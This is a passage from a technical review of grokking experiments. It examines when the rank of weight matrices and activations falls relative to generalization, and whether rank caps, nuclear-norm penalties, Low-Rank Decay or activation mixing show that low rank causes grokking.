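Mehendale and Chopra's second network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 128 units that square their inputs. They trained it on 35% of the table for 100,000 steps, using squared error and AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01. They ran 15 seeds on each of three tasks and defined the start of the fall as the first step where effective rank dropped below 99% of its previous maximum.

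| Task | Grokking onset | Start of fall, steps after onset | Steepest fall, steps after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 12,633 | 6,367 | 9,667 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 12,633 | 6,300 | 9,800 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 15,567 | 6,700 | 11,867 |

Effective rank started to fall after the onset of grokking in all 45 runs. On addition modulo 97, test accuracy rose from 37% at step 10,000 to 96% at step 12,500, while the average effective rank of the first weight matrix went from 115.7 to 115.9.

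Rank can even be near its peak when grokking begins. When Mehendale and Chopra wrote the first matrix as a product of two factors without limiting its rank, the network grokked much earlier, at about step 1,670. The matrix's effective rank dropped to 77 near step 330, rose to 106 at the onset of grokking, and then fell to 91 by step 8,000.

The late fall in the ordinary MLP depends on ε, a small constant (here 10⁻⁸) that AdamW adds to the typical gradient size before dividing by it, to prevent division by zero. By step 20,000 the gradients are so small that ε is the larger term for most weights. AdamW then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001/10⁻⁸, or 100,000. The strongest directions of the matrix keep growing, and effective rank falls.

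Mehendale and Chopra tested this by continuing three runs from step 20,000 with different values of ε. Effective rank started at 115.1. By step 100,000 it had fallen to 104.8 with the original ε and to 94.7 with an ε ten times smaller, but had risen to 117.8 with an ε 100 times larger. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in all three runs. Weight decay also had the opposite of its usual effect, because it restrained the growth of the strongest directions. Effective rank fell by 14.9% after the onset without weight decay, but by only 0.5% with a decay of 0.1. The fall in this network therefore marks a change in how the optimizer behaves, and its timing is weak evidence of when the network learned.

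### Rank at the onset and after long training

Researchers sometimes measure rank at the moment of generalization and treat it as a property of the solution. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Khanh tested whether that value lasts. The main experiments trained MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Khanh held the total weight norm at a fixed multiple of the norm an unconstrained run has when it groks, and trained for 200,000 steps with six seeds per setting. Khanh measured the squared-spectrum effective rank of the embedding matrix, which assigns a vector to each input number, and defined the onset of generalization as the first step at which median test accuracy reached 90%.

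Rank at the onset was three to five times its final value. On the addition task, it fell from about 50 to about 7 in the settings that grokked fastest. Two neighbouring settings, with norms of 1.00 and 1.05 times the reference value, had similar ranks at the onset (46 and 48) but very different ranks at the end (42 and 12). The network with the smaller norm never generalized completely, and its accuracy leveled off near 99%.

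The drop also occurred with ordinary weight decay and no fixed norm. The median rank fell from 37 to 18 on addition, from 35 to 18 on multiplication, and from 23 to 3 on parity, a task outside modular arithmetic. The drop was smaller in one-layer transformers, where the rank at onset was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times the final rank. Those transformers grokked erratically, and only 30 of 39 runs reached 90% test accuracy.

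Khanh also dated the end of the fall, defined as the first step at which rank had fallen 90% of the way from its onset value to its final value. In the MLPs, the end was about 18,000 steps after the onset for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, roughly doubling the training time. In the transformers, it was about 27,000 steps after. Khanh presents these delays as a correction to the claim that rank and accuracy change together. They show that the network has not finished losing rank when it generalizes. But they are compatible with the 900-step delay in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, because that delay is measured to the steepest part of the fall instead of its end.

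The measured end of the fall in rank also depends heavily on the tolerance. For addition, the median delay is 11,500 steps if rank has to cover 80% of the distance to its final value, 18,000 for 90% and 24,750 for 95%. Each halving of the remaining distance adds between 6,500 and 7,000 steps. A quantity that approaches its final value exponentially behaves this way and has no natural end point.

Rank may still change after it seems to have settled. In some MLPs with weak weight decay, rank was about 22 at the onset and then plateaued. Much later, the weight norm roughly doubled and rank dropped to about 4.

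In Khanh's MLPs, the end of the fall in rank tracked the onset of grokking less closely than the steepest point did in Mehendale and Chopra's runs. Larger norms delayed the onset, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.90 on the two tasks, but the correlations between norm and the end of the fall were only 0.29 and 0.18. Networks with larger norms grokked later but already had lower rank by then, so their rank had less far to fall. An earlier version with fewer settings gave correlations of 0.95 and 0.40, which weakened when Khanh added more settings.

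### How LayerNorm delays the fall

LayerNorm, a standard part of most transformers, shifts and rescales each token's vector to a fixed mean and spread. Khanh trained a transformer with and without it and compared how much of the embedding's total loss of rank was complete by the onset:

share complete = (initial rank − rank at onset) / (initial rank − final rank)

The share of the total fall in rank completed by the onset was 0.87 without LayerNorm, 0.25 with it, and 0.66 for an MLP trained in the same experiment. If rank fell from 100 to 20 over a whole run, a share of 0.87 would mean a rank of about 30 at the onset, or 1.5 times the final value. A share of 0.25 would mean a rank of 80, or four times the final value. In the actual runs, rank at the onset was about 1.5 times the final value without LayerNorm and 3.2 times with it.

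The share of rank loss that comes before the onset includes the early fall in rank from the random initial weights, so a high share does not mean that the network found a low-rank solution before it generalized. In Mehendale and Chopra's first feed-forward matrix, about 68% of the loss of effective rank since step 0 came before the onset, but only 37% of the second fall did.

The LayerNorm comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, so its direction is more reliable than its exact numbers. One possible explanation is that LayerNorm makes the layers after it insensitive to the scale of their input, which might let the network generalize while the embedding still has high rank. Khanh tested this, with criteria fixed in advance, by rescaling only the embedding vectors. The share was 0.90, about the same as with no normalization, so insensitivity to the embedding's scale is not enough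 to cause the delay. LayerNorm also centers each vector, applies adjustable scaling and acts inside every layer, and the experiment does not show which of these matters.

### Matrices with different schedules

Within one network, some matrices change much more than others. The table compares four matrices in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. The middle columns give the number of directions that hold 99% of the sum of squared singular values at step 15,000. By that step, 21 runs had grokked and 8 would do so later. The last column gives the share of the fall in effective rank since step 0 that came after the onset.

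| Matrix | Before onset | After onset | Fall after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 43.5 | 32.1 | 22% |
| First feed-forward | 67.2 | 22.4 | 31% |
| Second feed-forward | 59.1 | 15.0 | 38% |
| Unembedding | 57.2 | 24.7 | 37% |

After the onset, the count is 26% lower in the embedding, but 67% and 75% lower in the two feed-forward matrices. A study that tracked only the embedding would therefore find a much weaker link with grokking. In the attention layer, 62% of the value matrix's fall came after the onset, compared with 27% for the output matrix.

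*At-Grok Is Not Converged* reports that AlQuabeh and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in 2025. With weight decay between 0.001 and 0.005, the embedding's rank stayed largely stable while the first layer, and the product of the two, lost rank. Weak decay could explain why the embedding kept its rank. At a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.005 would shrink the initial weights to 61% of their size after 100,000 steps. Weak decay alone cannot explain why the first layer behaved differently. With ordinary weight decay, Khanh's own embeddings lost about half their rank after the onset, and Khanh treats the disagreement as unresolved.

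The design of the task can determine the rank of an attention head's query matrix. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the output depends only on attention from the final position, which always contains the equals sign. Each head therefore uses a single query vector, and every gradient for its query matrix has rank 1. As the initial weights decay, the stacked query matrices of the four heads are left with about four directions, whether or not the network groks.

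Query matrices change very late in some other tasks. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) trained transformers on Dyck-1, which requires tracking the nesting depth of brackets, and on SCAN, which requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions. With a weight decay of 1.0, test accuracy first reached 95% between steps 600 and 1,400 on Dyck and between steps 2,500 and 4,000 on SCAN. Xu followed the spectral gap, the difference σ1 − σ2 between the two largest singular values of the query matrix.

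The gap started at about 0.03 in both tasks and was still small at the onset of grokking. It kept widening for thousands of steps, reaching up to 1.89 on Dyck and 0.19 to 0.62 on SCAN. In the Dyck run that grokked at step 600, σ1 was about 1.24 and σ2 was below 0.001 at step 20,000, so the stable rank was almost exactly 1. Xu attributes the late change to weight decay acting on a network that already generalizes. By contrast, in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the gap opened before grokking.

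The spectral gap is not a measure of rank, because it doubles when the whole matrix doubles and does not depend on any singular value after the second. Even so, the Dyck result shows that a query matrix can approach rank 1 long after the network has learned the task.

The order can reverse when we measure the network's activations (its internal vectors) instead of its weights. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly the activations before the output layer vary across directions, using the entropy of the variances divided by its largest possible value. In ten transformer runs on modular arithmetic, this measure fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* cites a related 2024 result, in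 which the rank of the features in deep MLPs fell as the networks grokked.

These results are compatible with a later fall in the rank of the weights. Activations depend on the inputs and on all the earlier layers together, so they can concentrate in a few directions while each weight matrix still has high rank.

### Whether stable rank and effective rank give the same dates

Stable rank and effective rank do not always start to fall at the same time, even for a single matrix. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, stable rank began to fall around the onset, about 6,400 steps before effective rank had fallen by 1%.

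Growth in the largest singular values can explain this gap, because it lowers stable rank much more than effective rank. If one of 100 equal singular values doubles, stable rank drops from 100 to 25.75, but effective rank drops only to 99.6, too small a change to meet the 1% rule.

Once both have started falling, they follow similar schedules. The next table gives the average effective rank of the MLP's first matrix and the stable rank implied by its average norms.

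| Step | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 42.7 | 114.4 |
| 30,000 | 37.8 | 110.9 |
| 50,000 | 30.0 | 107.0 |
| 100,000 | 23.6 | 104.0 |

By step 50,000, stable rank had completed 66% of its fall from its step-20,000 value, and effective rank had completed 71%. The measures differ in when the decline starts and how large it is, but its later course is fairly similar in both.

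In Khanh's MLPs trained on addition with ordinary weight decay, both measures of rank were still above their final values at the onset of grokking. Squared-spectrum effective rank was about 2.5 times its final value, and stable rank was 1.4 to 1.7 times its own. The smaller ratio does not necessarily mean that stable rank settled earlier, because it may have changed less overall.

Omitting the exponential from effective rank leaves the entropy, which falls fastest at a slightly different time. If effective rank follows an S-shaped curve from 74 to 30, it falls fastest at the midpoint, but the entropy falls fastest when 61% of that drop is complete. If going from 10% to 90% of the drop takes 3,000 steps, the difference is about 300 steps. Yunis and colleagues plotted the entropy, so their curves would show the steepest fall a little later than Mehendale and Chopra's measure would.

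### Why the published dates disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once each date is matched to the event it describes.

| Source | Object and measure | Event | Average or median time relative to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Transformer activations, normalized entropy | Crosses about 0.61 | 1,020 steps before |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Transformer's first feed-forward matrix, effective rank | Second fall starts | 1,888 steps before |
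| Mehendale and Chopra | Same matrix and measure | Second fall is steepest | 905 steps after |
| Mehendale and Chopra | MLP's first matrix, effective rank | Falls 1% below maximum | 6,367 steps after |
| *At-Grok Is Not Converged* | MLP embedding on addition, squared-spectrum effective rank | 90% of fall complete | 18,000 steps after |

The date assigned to grokking also depends on the accuracy threshold, and the table combines thresholds of 90%, 95% and 99%. In Xu's Dyck experiments, test accuracy for three seeds first reached 95% at steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000. With the same seeds and learning rate, the onsets were at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 when Xu required at least 98% in three consecutive evaluations. A change in rank at step 2,000 would therefore come after all three onsets by the first definition and before all three by the second.

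In Khanh's addition experiments, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% made the median onset about 4,000 steps later, yet the delay grew from 18,000 to 20,000 steps. The end of the delay also moved later because rank was lower at the later onset, so covering 90% of the remaining distance brought it closer to its final value.

Checkpoints must be close together to reveal a short delay. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, two events 905 steps apart would fall in the same interval about four times out of five. Xu originally saved a checkpoint every 200 steps in the Dyck runs, which left only three intervals before an onset at step 600. Xu therefore repeated that run with a checkpoint every 50 steps.

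Short runs can miss the fall in rank or end before it finishes. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP would have shown almost no loss of effective rank if training had stopped at step 20,000, more than 7,000 steps after the onset. Their transformers trained for 25,000 steps, so the run that grokked at step 21,000 had 4,000 steps left. A decline lasting 27,000 steps after the onset, like the one in Khanh's transformers, could not have finished in any of those transformer runs.

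## Whether the fall is specific to grokking, and whether it causes it

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the steepest fall in effective rank closely follows the onset of grokking. This may be because weight decay lowers rank in any long run and also happens to be what grokking needs, or because low rank itself makes the network generalize. Runs that memorize without generalizing help test whether weight decay is the whole explanation. To test whether low rank causes generalization, researchers have to force the rank down.

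### The argument that the fall is only weight decay

The argument has three premises:

- Weight decay lowers effective rank by itself.
- Networks that grok usually train under strong weight decay.
- A network with the same decay would therefore lose as much rank without grokking.

Weight decay alone does not lower effective rank. Mehendale and Chopra continued training three of their MLPs from step 20,000, using gradient descent with a learning rate so small that almost all the change in the weights came from decay. By step 100,000, the Frobenius norm of the first matrix had dropped from 726 to 326, as expected from decay alone, but its effective rank was still 115.1.

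Once a network has memorized its training data, gradient updates might stop maintaining the surplus directions in its weight matrices. Weight decay would then remove those directions whether or not the network generalizes. If so, networks that only memorize should lose as much rank as networks that grok.

### Transformers that memorized but did not grok

Seven of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers memorized their training sums but did not generalize within 25,000 steps. The table compares these seven with the 29 that grokked. The fall is how much effective rank the first feed-forward matrix lost between step 4,000 and the end of training.

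| Runs | Initial weights left at step 4,000 | Fall in effective rank | Steepest fall per 1,000 steps | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay 1.0, grokked (29) | 2% | 60% | 10.4 | at least 95% |
| Decay 1.0, not grokked (1) | 2% | 15% | 4.0 | 8% |
| Decay 0.3, not grokked (3) | 30% | 17–19% | 4.3–4.6 | 9–13% |
| Decay 0.1, not grokked (3) | 67% | 22–23% | 2.1–2.3 | 2–4% |

The contrast between 60% and 15–23% is large, but six of the seven controls had weaker weight decay than the runs that grokked. Weaker decay delays grokking and slows the removal of surplus directions, so it could explain both the controls' failure to grok and their smaller fall in rank. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, raising the decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to grok from 1,090 passes through the data to 83. Nearly all the networks in that study grokked at a decay of 0.1, with half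 the table as training data. Mehendale and Chopra's controls had only 30% and might have grokked with more time.

Among the controls, the runs with the weakest decay unexpectedly lost the most rank, partly because their random initial weights were still decaying. At a decay of 0.1, the share of the initial weights that remained fell from 67% at step 4,000 to 8% at the end, so part of the 22–23% fall in rank is unrelated to memorized components.

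Only the non-grokking run with a decay of 1.0 avoids these problems. It differs from the 29 grokking runs only in its random seed, and it lost 15% of its effective rank, while they lost an average of 60% (standard deviation 5 points). One run is not enough to measure how much such controls vary. But the grokking runs also serve as controls before their own onsets, and the non-grokking run resembled them at that stage. At step 12,500, it needed 86 directions to hold 99% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with averages of 72 in runs that had not yet grokked and 32 in runs past their onset.

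The matched control had not grokked when training stopped, but it may have been close. Its test accuracy rose from 3% at step 5,000 to 8% at the end, and its count of directions fell from 78 to 68 over the last 5,000 steps. The comparison is still valid because, according to the argument, the control's rank should have fallen anyway.

The fall is more specific to grokking in the second feed-forward matrix than in the embedding. In the feed-forward matrix, the final count averaged 12 directions in Mehendale and Chopra's grokked runs and was 61–79 in the seven controls. In the embedding, it averaged 30 in the grokked runs and was 34–37 in the controls with a decay of 0.3, so a low count there is poor evidence of grokking.

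Detecting that a fall has begun is also much less informative than measuring its size. Mehendale and Chopra tried an alarm based on the sum of the fourth powers of a matrix's normalized singular values, which rises as those values concentrate in fewer directions. The alarm went off when this sum rose three standard deviations above its average over the first 5,000 steps. On the first feed-forward matrix, it went off before the onset in all 14 grokking runs tested, but it also went off in all seven controls.

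### Networks trained on random labels

Another way to prevent generalization is to shuffle the answers and leave the weight decay unchanged. Mehendale and Chopra did this with five MLPs. Effective rank fell by 1.1% in these networks, compared with 10.5% in the MLPs that grokked.

This control is weaker than it looks, because the networks trained on shuffled answers never finished memorizing. Their training accuracy passed 90% around step 7,300 but fell back to 84% by the end. In the MLPs that grok, the late fall in rank begins only once the gradients have become extremely small. A network that still gets 16% of its training examples wrong probably has larger gradients, so it might keep its rank because of those gradients rather than because it failed to generalize.

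Yunis and colleagues trained four-layer MLPs on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels. They used three seeds and trained for 300 epochs without weight decay, keeping the learning rate constant so that a schedule could not affect the result. Both sets of networks reached zero training error. The effective rank of the middle layers was low with true labels and much higher with random labels. Neighbouring layers aligned at first in both cases, but stayed aligned only with true labels.

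These networks had no weight decay, so decay cannot explain the difference in rank. However, the experiment does not involve grokking, because networks trained on true labels start to generalize without a long delay. It links low rank to labels with structure the network can learn. Random labels may also require larger changes to the weights, which would spread over more directions.

### An MLP that loses more rank with less decay

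Mehendale and Chopra's MLP is more direct evidence against the argument, because it groks without weight decay and loses more rank that way than with decay. The next table covers five strengths of decay, with five seeds each. The last two columns give the largest singular value of the first matrix and the combined size of its 63 weakest directions, each at steps 20,000 and 100,000.

| Weight decay | Grokking onset | Fall in effective rank after onset | σ1 | Weakest 63 directions |
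|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,700 | 14.9% | 114 → 251 | 320 → 358 |
| 0.001 | 12,700 | 14.4% | 113 → 249 | 320 → 354 |
| 0.01 | 12,700 | 9.7% | 111 → 205 | 320 → 347 |
| 0.05 | 12,800 | 2.2% | 101 → 151 | 321 → 342 |
| 0.1 | 13,400 | 0.5% | 92 → 108 | 311 → 346 |

The weak directions grew slightly at every strength of decay, so the fall always came from faster growth in the strong ones. Mehendale and Chopra's measurements show how this happens:

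1. After grokking, the network answers every sum correctly but its outputs are still too small. At step 20,000, the median output for the correct answer is 0.60, while the target is 1. Doubling all the weights multiplies the outputs by eight, so a modest growth in the weights lowers the loss.
2. The gradient that favours this growth is tiny. Its typical size is below AdamW's constant ε for 87% of the weights at step 20,000, and for nearly all of them by step 100,000. AdamW therefore acts like gradient descent with an effective learning rate of 100,000.
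3. At this rate, the outward push on the weights is 2.4 times as strong as the inward pull of weight decay at step 20,000. The pull grows with the weights, and by step 100,000 the two are nearly in balance.
4. The growth goes mainly to directions that are already strong. The 65 strongest directions receive 43% of the squared gradient at step 20,000 and 87% at step 100,000.

Stronger decay brings push and pull into balance at a smaller weight norm. The leading directions stop growing sooner, and effective rank stays higher.

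If the effective learning rate governs the fall, AdamW should not be essential. Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with other optimizers, adjusting the decay so that it shrank the weights by the same fraction at each step. Effective rank started at 115.1 and ended at these values:

| Effective learning rate | AdamW | Gradient descent | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
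| 1,000 | 117.8 | 117.8 | 117.8 |
| 10,000 | 114.8 | 114.6 | 114.6 |
| 100,000 | 104.8 | 108.3 | 103.8 |

At a given effective learning rate, the optimizers give nearly the same result, except that plain gradient descent falls somewhat short at 100,000. Large steps therefore cause the late fall, which requires neither AdamW nor weight decay.

Changing the loss to cross-entropy produces a similar reversal. At a learning rate of 0.01, raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 moved the onset from step 10,100 to step 2,300. It also raised the final effective rank from 71 to 116, about the level of an untrained matrix. The stronger decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, the same rate as in the transformers, but the transformers lost 60% of their effective rank while this MLP lost almost none.

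Weight decay alone therefore does not determine how far rank falls. It could still be necessary for the fall in the transformers, where it may remove directions that the gradients no longer sustain after the network finds a general solution. Mehendale and Chopra have no transformer that groks without weight decay, so their experiments do not rule this out.

### The argument that low rank causes grokking

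*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* suggests that the network first memorizes, and that weight decay then pushes it towards generalization by lowering its rank. This explanation assumes that memorizing takes more directions than the general solution, so that pressure towards low rank favors the general solution over memorizing. If it is right, lowering the rank sooner should make grokking happen earlier, as long as enough directions remain for the general solution.

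Observing the order of events more closely would not test this prediction. Mehendale and Chopra checked whether past changes in test accuracy helped predict changes in effective rank in their MLPs, and whether the reverse was true. Test accuracy helped predict effective rank in all 15 runs, and the reverse held in at most six. They point out that this result mostly reflects which event came first, because test accuracy stays at 100% for most of training.

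### Rank caps need a factorized control

Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank by writing a weight matrix as a product, W = AB, which changes training even without a cap. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, a gradient-descent step on A and B with learning rate η changes W by about

−η(GBᵀB + AAᵀG)

A direction that is strong in the factors receives a larger update than a weak one. Weight decay on A and B also penalizes the nuclear norm of W. This effect is negligible at the MLP's decay of 0.01 but strong at the transformers' 1.0.

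In the MLP, the product form without a rank cap moved the onset of grokking from step 12,483 to step 1,667, about 7.5 times earlier. On the two other tasks, the networks grokked 7.2 and 8.4 times sooner. Capping the rank of the product delayed grokking. The onset came at step 2,450 with a cap of 64 and at step 4,133 with a cap of 32, and networks with caps of 16 or 8 did not grok within 100,000 steps. With the cap of 32, grokking took 2.5 times as long as in the uncapped product but was still three times faster than in the ordinary MLP, so a comparison with the ordinary MLP alone would make low rank appear to speed up grokking.

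The uncapped product's effective rank starts at 93, compared with 115 for the ordinary matrix, and dips further before the onset. This lower rank might be why the network groks so early, in which case the uncapped product is not a neutral control. But its rank has climbed back to near its peak by the time the network generalizes, and tighter caps did not help, as they should have if low rank were the reason for the speed-up.

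The MLP is still not an ideal test, because its general solution uses most of the 128 available directions and a cap may leave too few. The transformer's solution needs only about 13 directions of the first feed-forward matrix and 8 of the embedding, so most of the caps in the next table leave more than it needs. Mehendale and Chopra used five seeds per setting and averaged the onset over the runs that grokked.

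| Matrix | Inner dimension | Runs that grokked | Mean onset | Mean final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in product form | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 100% |
| First feed-forward | 128 (no cap) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| First feed-forward | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| First feed-forward | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
| First feed-forward | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| First feed-forward | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
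| Embedding | 128 (no cap) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100% |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – | 11.9% |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – | 13.7% |

Some capped settings have earlier average onsets than their controls, but only because the averages leave out failed runs. With the embedding capped at 24, four runs grokked at an average step of 16,312 and one had not grokked by step 25,000. Even if the failed run had grokked at step 25,000, the average over all five would have been 18,050, the same as the control's.

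The transformer results rule out less than the table suggests, because onset times vary so much between seeds. The 250-step difference between a cap of 32 and no cap on the feed-forward matrix has a standard error of about 3,150 steps, so a real speed-up of several thousand steps could have gone unnoticed. The embedding results are also erratic. Four of five runs grokked with a cap of 24, but only one of five did with a looser cap of 32. The number of runs that failed to grok is better evidence than the average onset times. All ten uncapped runs in product form grokked, compared with 18 of the 40 capped runs.

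The uncapped product ends at about the same low effective rank as the capped versions, probably because weight decay acts on both factors. The comparison therefore tests whether a hard cap helps a network that would become low-rank anyway.

### Penalties on rank

A penalty on singular values avoids the product form. Mehendale and Chopra added the nuclear norm of the MLP's first matrix, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the loss from the start of training. They used five seeds for each coefficient. With a coefficient of 10⁻⁷, effective rank was 78.5 at step 11,500, compared with 115.9 without the penalty, and the network grokked at step 16,200 instead of 12,700. Coefficients of 3 × 10⁻⁸ or less barely changed when grokking began, and coefficients of 3 × 10⁻⁷ or more prevented learning.

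The delay counts against the idea that lower rank is enough to speed up grokking, but the penalty also shrinks the weights, and weight norm may influence grokking separately. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests this by holding the norm at several fixed levels while still running AdamW at the same learning rate. The norm controlled the time to grok in networks where it sets the scale of the function they compute, but had less influence, or none, in networks with normalization layers. Because the penalty changes both rank and norm, it is unclear which of them caused the delay.

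Pressure towards low rank can cause delayed generalization when the correct answer is itself a low-rank matrix. Suppose a network has to find the unknown entry x in a 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, x), and the true matrix contains only ones. Among matrices that fit the three known entries, the one with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 1, which is the correct, rank-1 answer, while the one with the smallest Frobenius norm has x = 0. With a weak nuclear-norm penalty, gradient descent fits the known entries quickly but moves x towards 1 slowly, so it reaches the correct answer long after it has fitted the training data.

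*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) finds this pattern in low-rank matrix factorization, where a nuclear-norm penalty produced grokking but an ordinary squared-norm penalty did not. For such problems, the paper recommends using the weakest penalty that works and training far beyond overfitting. The result shows that low-rank pressure can cause grokking in tasks where low rank defines the right answer. Modular addition may not be such a task, since the MLP solves it using nearly all its directions.

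*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) penalizes the entropy of each weight matrix's singular values, which is the logarithm of effective rank. Shrinking the whole matrix lowers its nuclear norm but not this entropy, so the entropy penalty targets rank more specifically. Truong and colleagues describe this penalty as inducing grokking. That would support a causal role for the penalty, although it could also work by changing how the optimizer moves through weight space.

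### Low-Rank Decay

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) reports the result most favourable to the causal argument. It studies a two-layer transformer that rescales every query and key to a fixed length, so doubling the query matrix doesn't change the network's output. The loss gradient therefore has no component along the matrix itself, which is the only direction in which ordinary weight decay acts. Once the network has memorized its data and the gradients have nearly vanished, ordinary decay keeps shrinking the matrix without changing the relative sizes of its singular values or the network's output.

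Low-Rank Decay instead subtracts a multiple of UVᵀ from W, where W = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. UVᵀ has the same singular directions as W, but its singular values all equal 1, so every singular value of W falls by the same amount, as under weight decay on two factors. Li approximates UVᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications to avoid computing the decomposition at every step. The subtraction is scaled to have the same Frobenius norm as an ordinary decay step with the same coefficient.

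When trained on 40% of the addition table, the network with Low-Rank Decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the network with ordinary decay stayed below 50%. Under Low-Rank Decay, the stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to about 3 within the first 500 steps, compared with about 25 under ordinary decay. Low-Rank Decay also led to generalization in more of the tested combinations of data fraction and decay strength, especially with 40–60% of the data.

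Several features of the comparison prevent a causal conclusion:

- Li applied ordinary decay to nearly all the weights, including the embedding, but applied Low-Rank Decay only to the attention and feed-forward matrices. The difference could come from which weights decayed.
- The coefficients went no higher than 0.05, while transformers in grokking experiments often use a decay of 1.0. Ordinary decay might have performed much better at its usual strength.
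- Low rank in query matrices is not specific to grokking. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, these matrices kept only about four directions whether or not the network generalized.

It is also unclear whether Low-Rank Decay caused the early collapse in stable rank. Li does not state the learning rate. At 0.001, a common choice, the strongest setting would subtract only 2.5% of the root-mean-square singular value in 500 steps, so most of the collapse would have to come from gradient updates. Li's theory also describes the period after memorization, and the collapse happened much earlier than that.

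Li calls the work a preliminary draft that still needs results from multiple seeds, and says it has not established a causal link between the collapse in rank and generalization. The draft shows that changing the regularizer can coincide with faster grokking, and it gives a plausible reason why that might happen in normalized networks.

### Interventions on activations

Truong and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to prevent the fall in the normalized entropy of a transformer's activations. At every training step, they replaced each example's activation vector z with

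0.9z + 0.1z′

where z′ comes from another example in the batch. The ten ordinary runs grokked at an average of step 14,360, and the ten runs with mixing grokked at an average of step 19,420 (p = 0.044).

Mixing might have delayed grokking by changing the weight norm. A further 30 runs kept the mixing but rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs. Twenty-eight of them grokked, on average 8,304 steps later than the ordinary runs (p = 0.00005), so a change in norm probably doesn't explain the delay. But the delay was longer than with mixing alone, so the rescaling may have slowed training too. Runs with rescaling but no mixing would show by how much.

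The experiment gives weaker evidence about entropy. If the two examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so each direction's share of the variance stays the same, and so does the entropy. Any effect of mixing on the entropy would therefore be indirect. Mixing adds part of a wrong example to each input of the output layer, which could slow learning and so keep the entropy high for longer. Truong and colleagues acknowledge possible side effects on the gradients and on AdamW's internal averages, so they call their evidence "interventional" rather than causal.

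All ten networks with mixing still grokked. Either their entropy stayed above the usual threshold, which would show that a network can grok without crossing it, or mixing only postponed the crossing.

Low entropy was also not enough for generalization. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, Truong and colleagues saw the normalized entropy fall from 0.76 to 0.15, while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They suggest that attention helps a network find the right structure. But attention cannot be essential, since all 45 of Mehendale and Chopra's main MLP runs grokked, and so did the variants with ReLU units.

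Even a perfect intervention on activations would not show that a fall in the rank of the weights causes grokking.

### What the interventions can support

The table compares the interventions on modular addition.

| Intervention | Compared with | Runs | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank cap on transformer weights (Mehendale and Chopra) | Same product form, no cap | 5 per setting | No clear speed-up and many failures | A cap from the start does not reliably help |
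| Rank cap on MLP weights (Mehendale and Chopra) | Same product form, no cap | 3 per setting | 1.5 to 2.5 times slower, or no grokking | A cap hurts when the solution needs many directions |
| Nuclear-norm penalty on MLP weights (Mehendale and Chopra) | No penalty | 5 per strength | 3,500 steps later | Lower rank is not enough to speed up grokking |
| Low-Rank Decay (Li) | Ordinary decay on more of the weights | No multi-seed results | Faster grokking | The choice of regularizer may matter |
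| Mixing activations (Truong and colleagues) | No mixing | 10 per group | About 5,000 steps later | Disturbing activations delays grokking |
| Mixing with matched norm (Truong and colleagues) | No mixing | 30, of which 28 grokked | 8,304 steps later | Weight norm does not explain the delay |

The best-controlled experiments that change the weights' rank give no sign that low rank speeds up grokking. However, they all intervene from the start of training, while the causal argument concerns a network that has already memorized its data. Capping the rank early might interfere with learning in ways that capping it later would not. A more direct test would be to train transformers in product form until they have memorized the data, then cap the rank in half of them and hold the weight norm equal in both groups.

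## Whether a lower measured rank means the network uses fewer directions

A rank measure describes the singular values of one matrix. The number of directions the network needs from that matrix also depends on which inputs reach it and what later layers do with its output. A direction with a large singular value has no effect if every input has no component along it. A later layer can also cancel the differences between large and small singular values, as in the earlier example of two diagonal matrices whose product is the identity. Researchers test which directions a network needs by deleting some and running the network again.

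### Two ways to count the directions a network needs

Truncating a matrix to its top k singular directions keeps the k largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. Mehendale and Chopra truncate one trained matrix at a time, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and look for the smallest k that passes a test. They use two tests:

- The accuracy count is the smallest k that keeps 99% of the network's test accuracy.
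- The output count is the smallest k that keeps the outputs within 10%. If f contains the outputs for all test inputs and fₖ contains the outputs after truncation, this means ‖fₖ − f‖ ≤ 0.1‖f‖ in the Frobenius norm.

For networks trained with cross-entropy, the researchers first subtract the mean output for each input, because adding the same number to every output does not affect the prediction.

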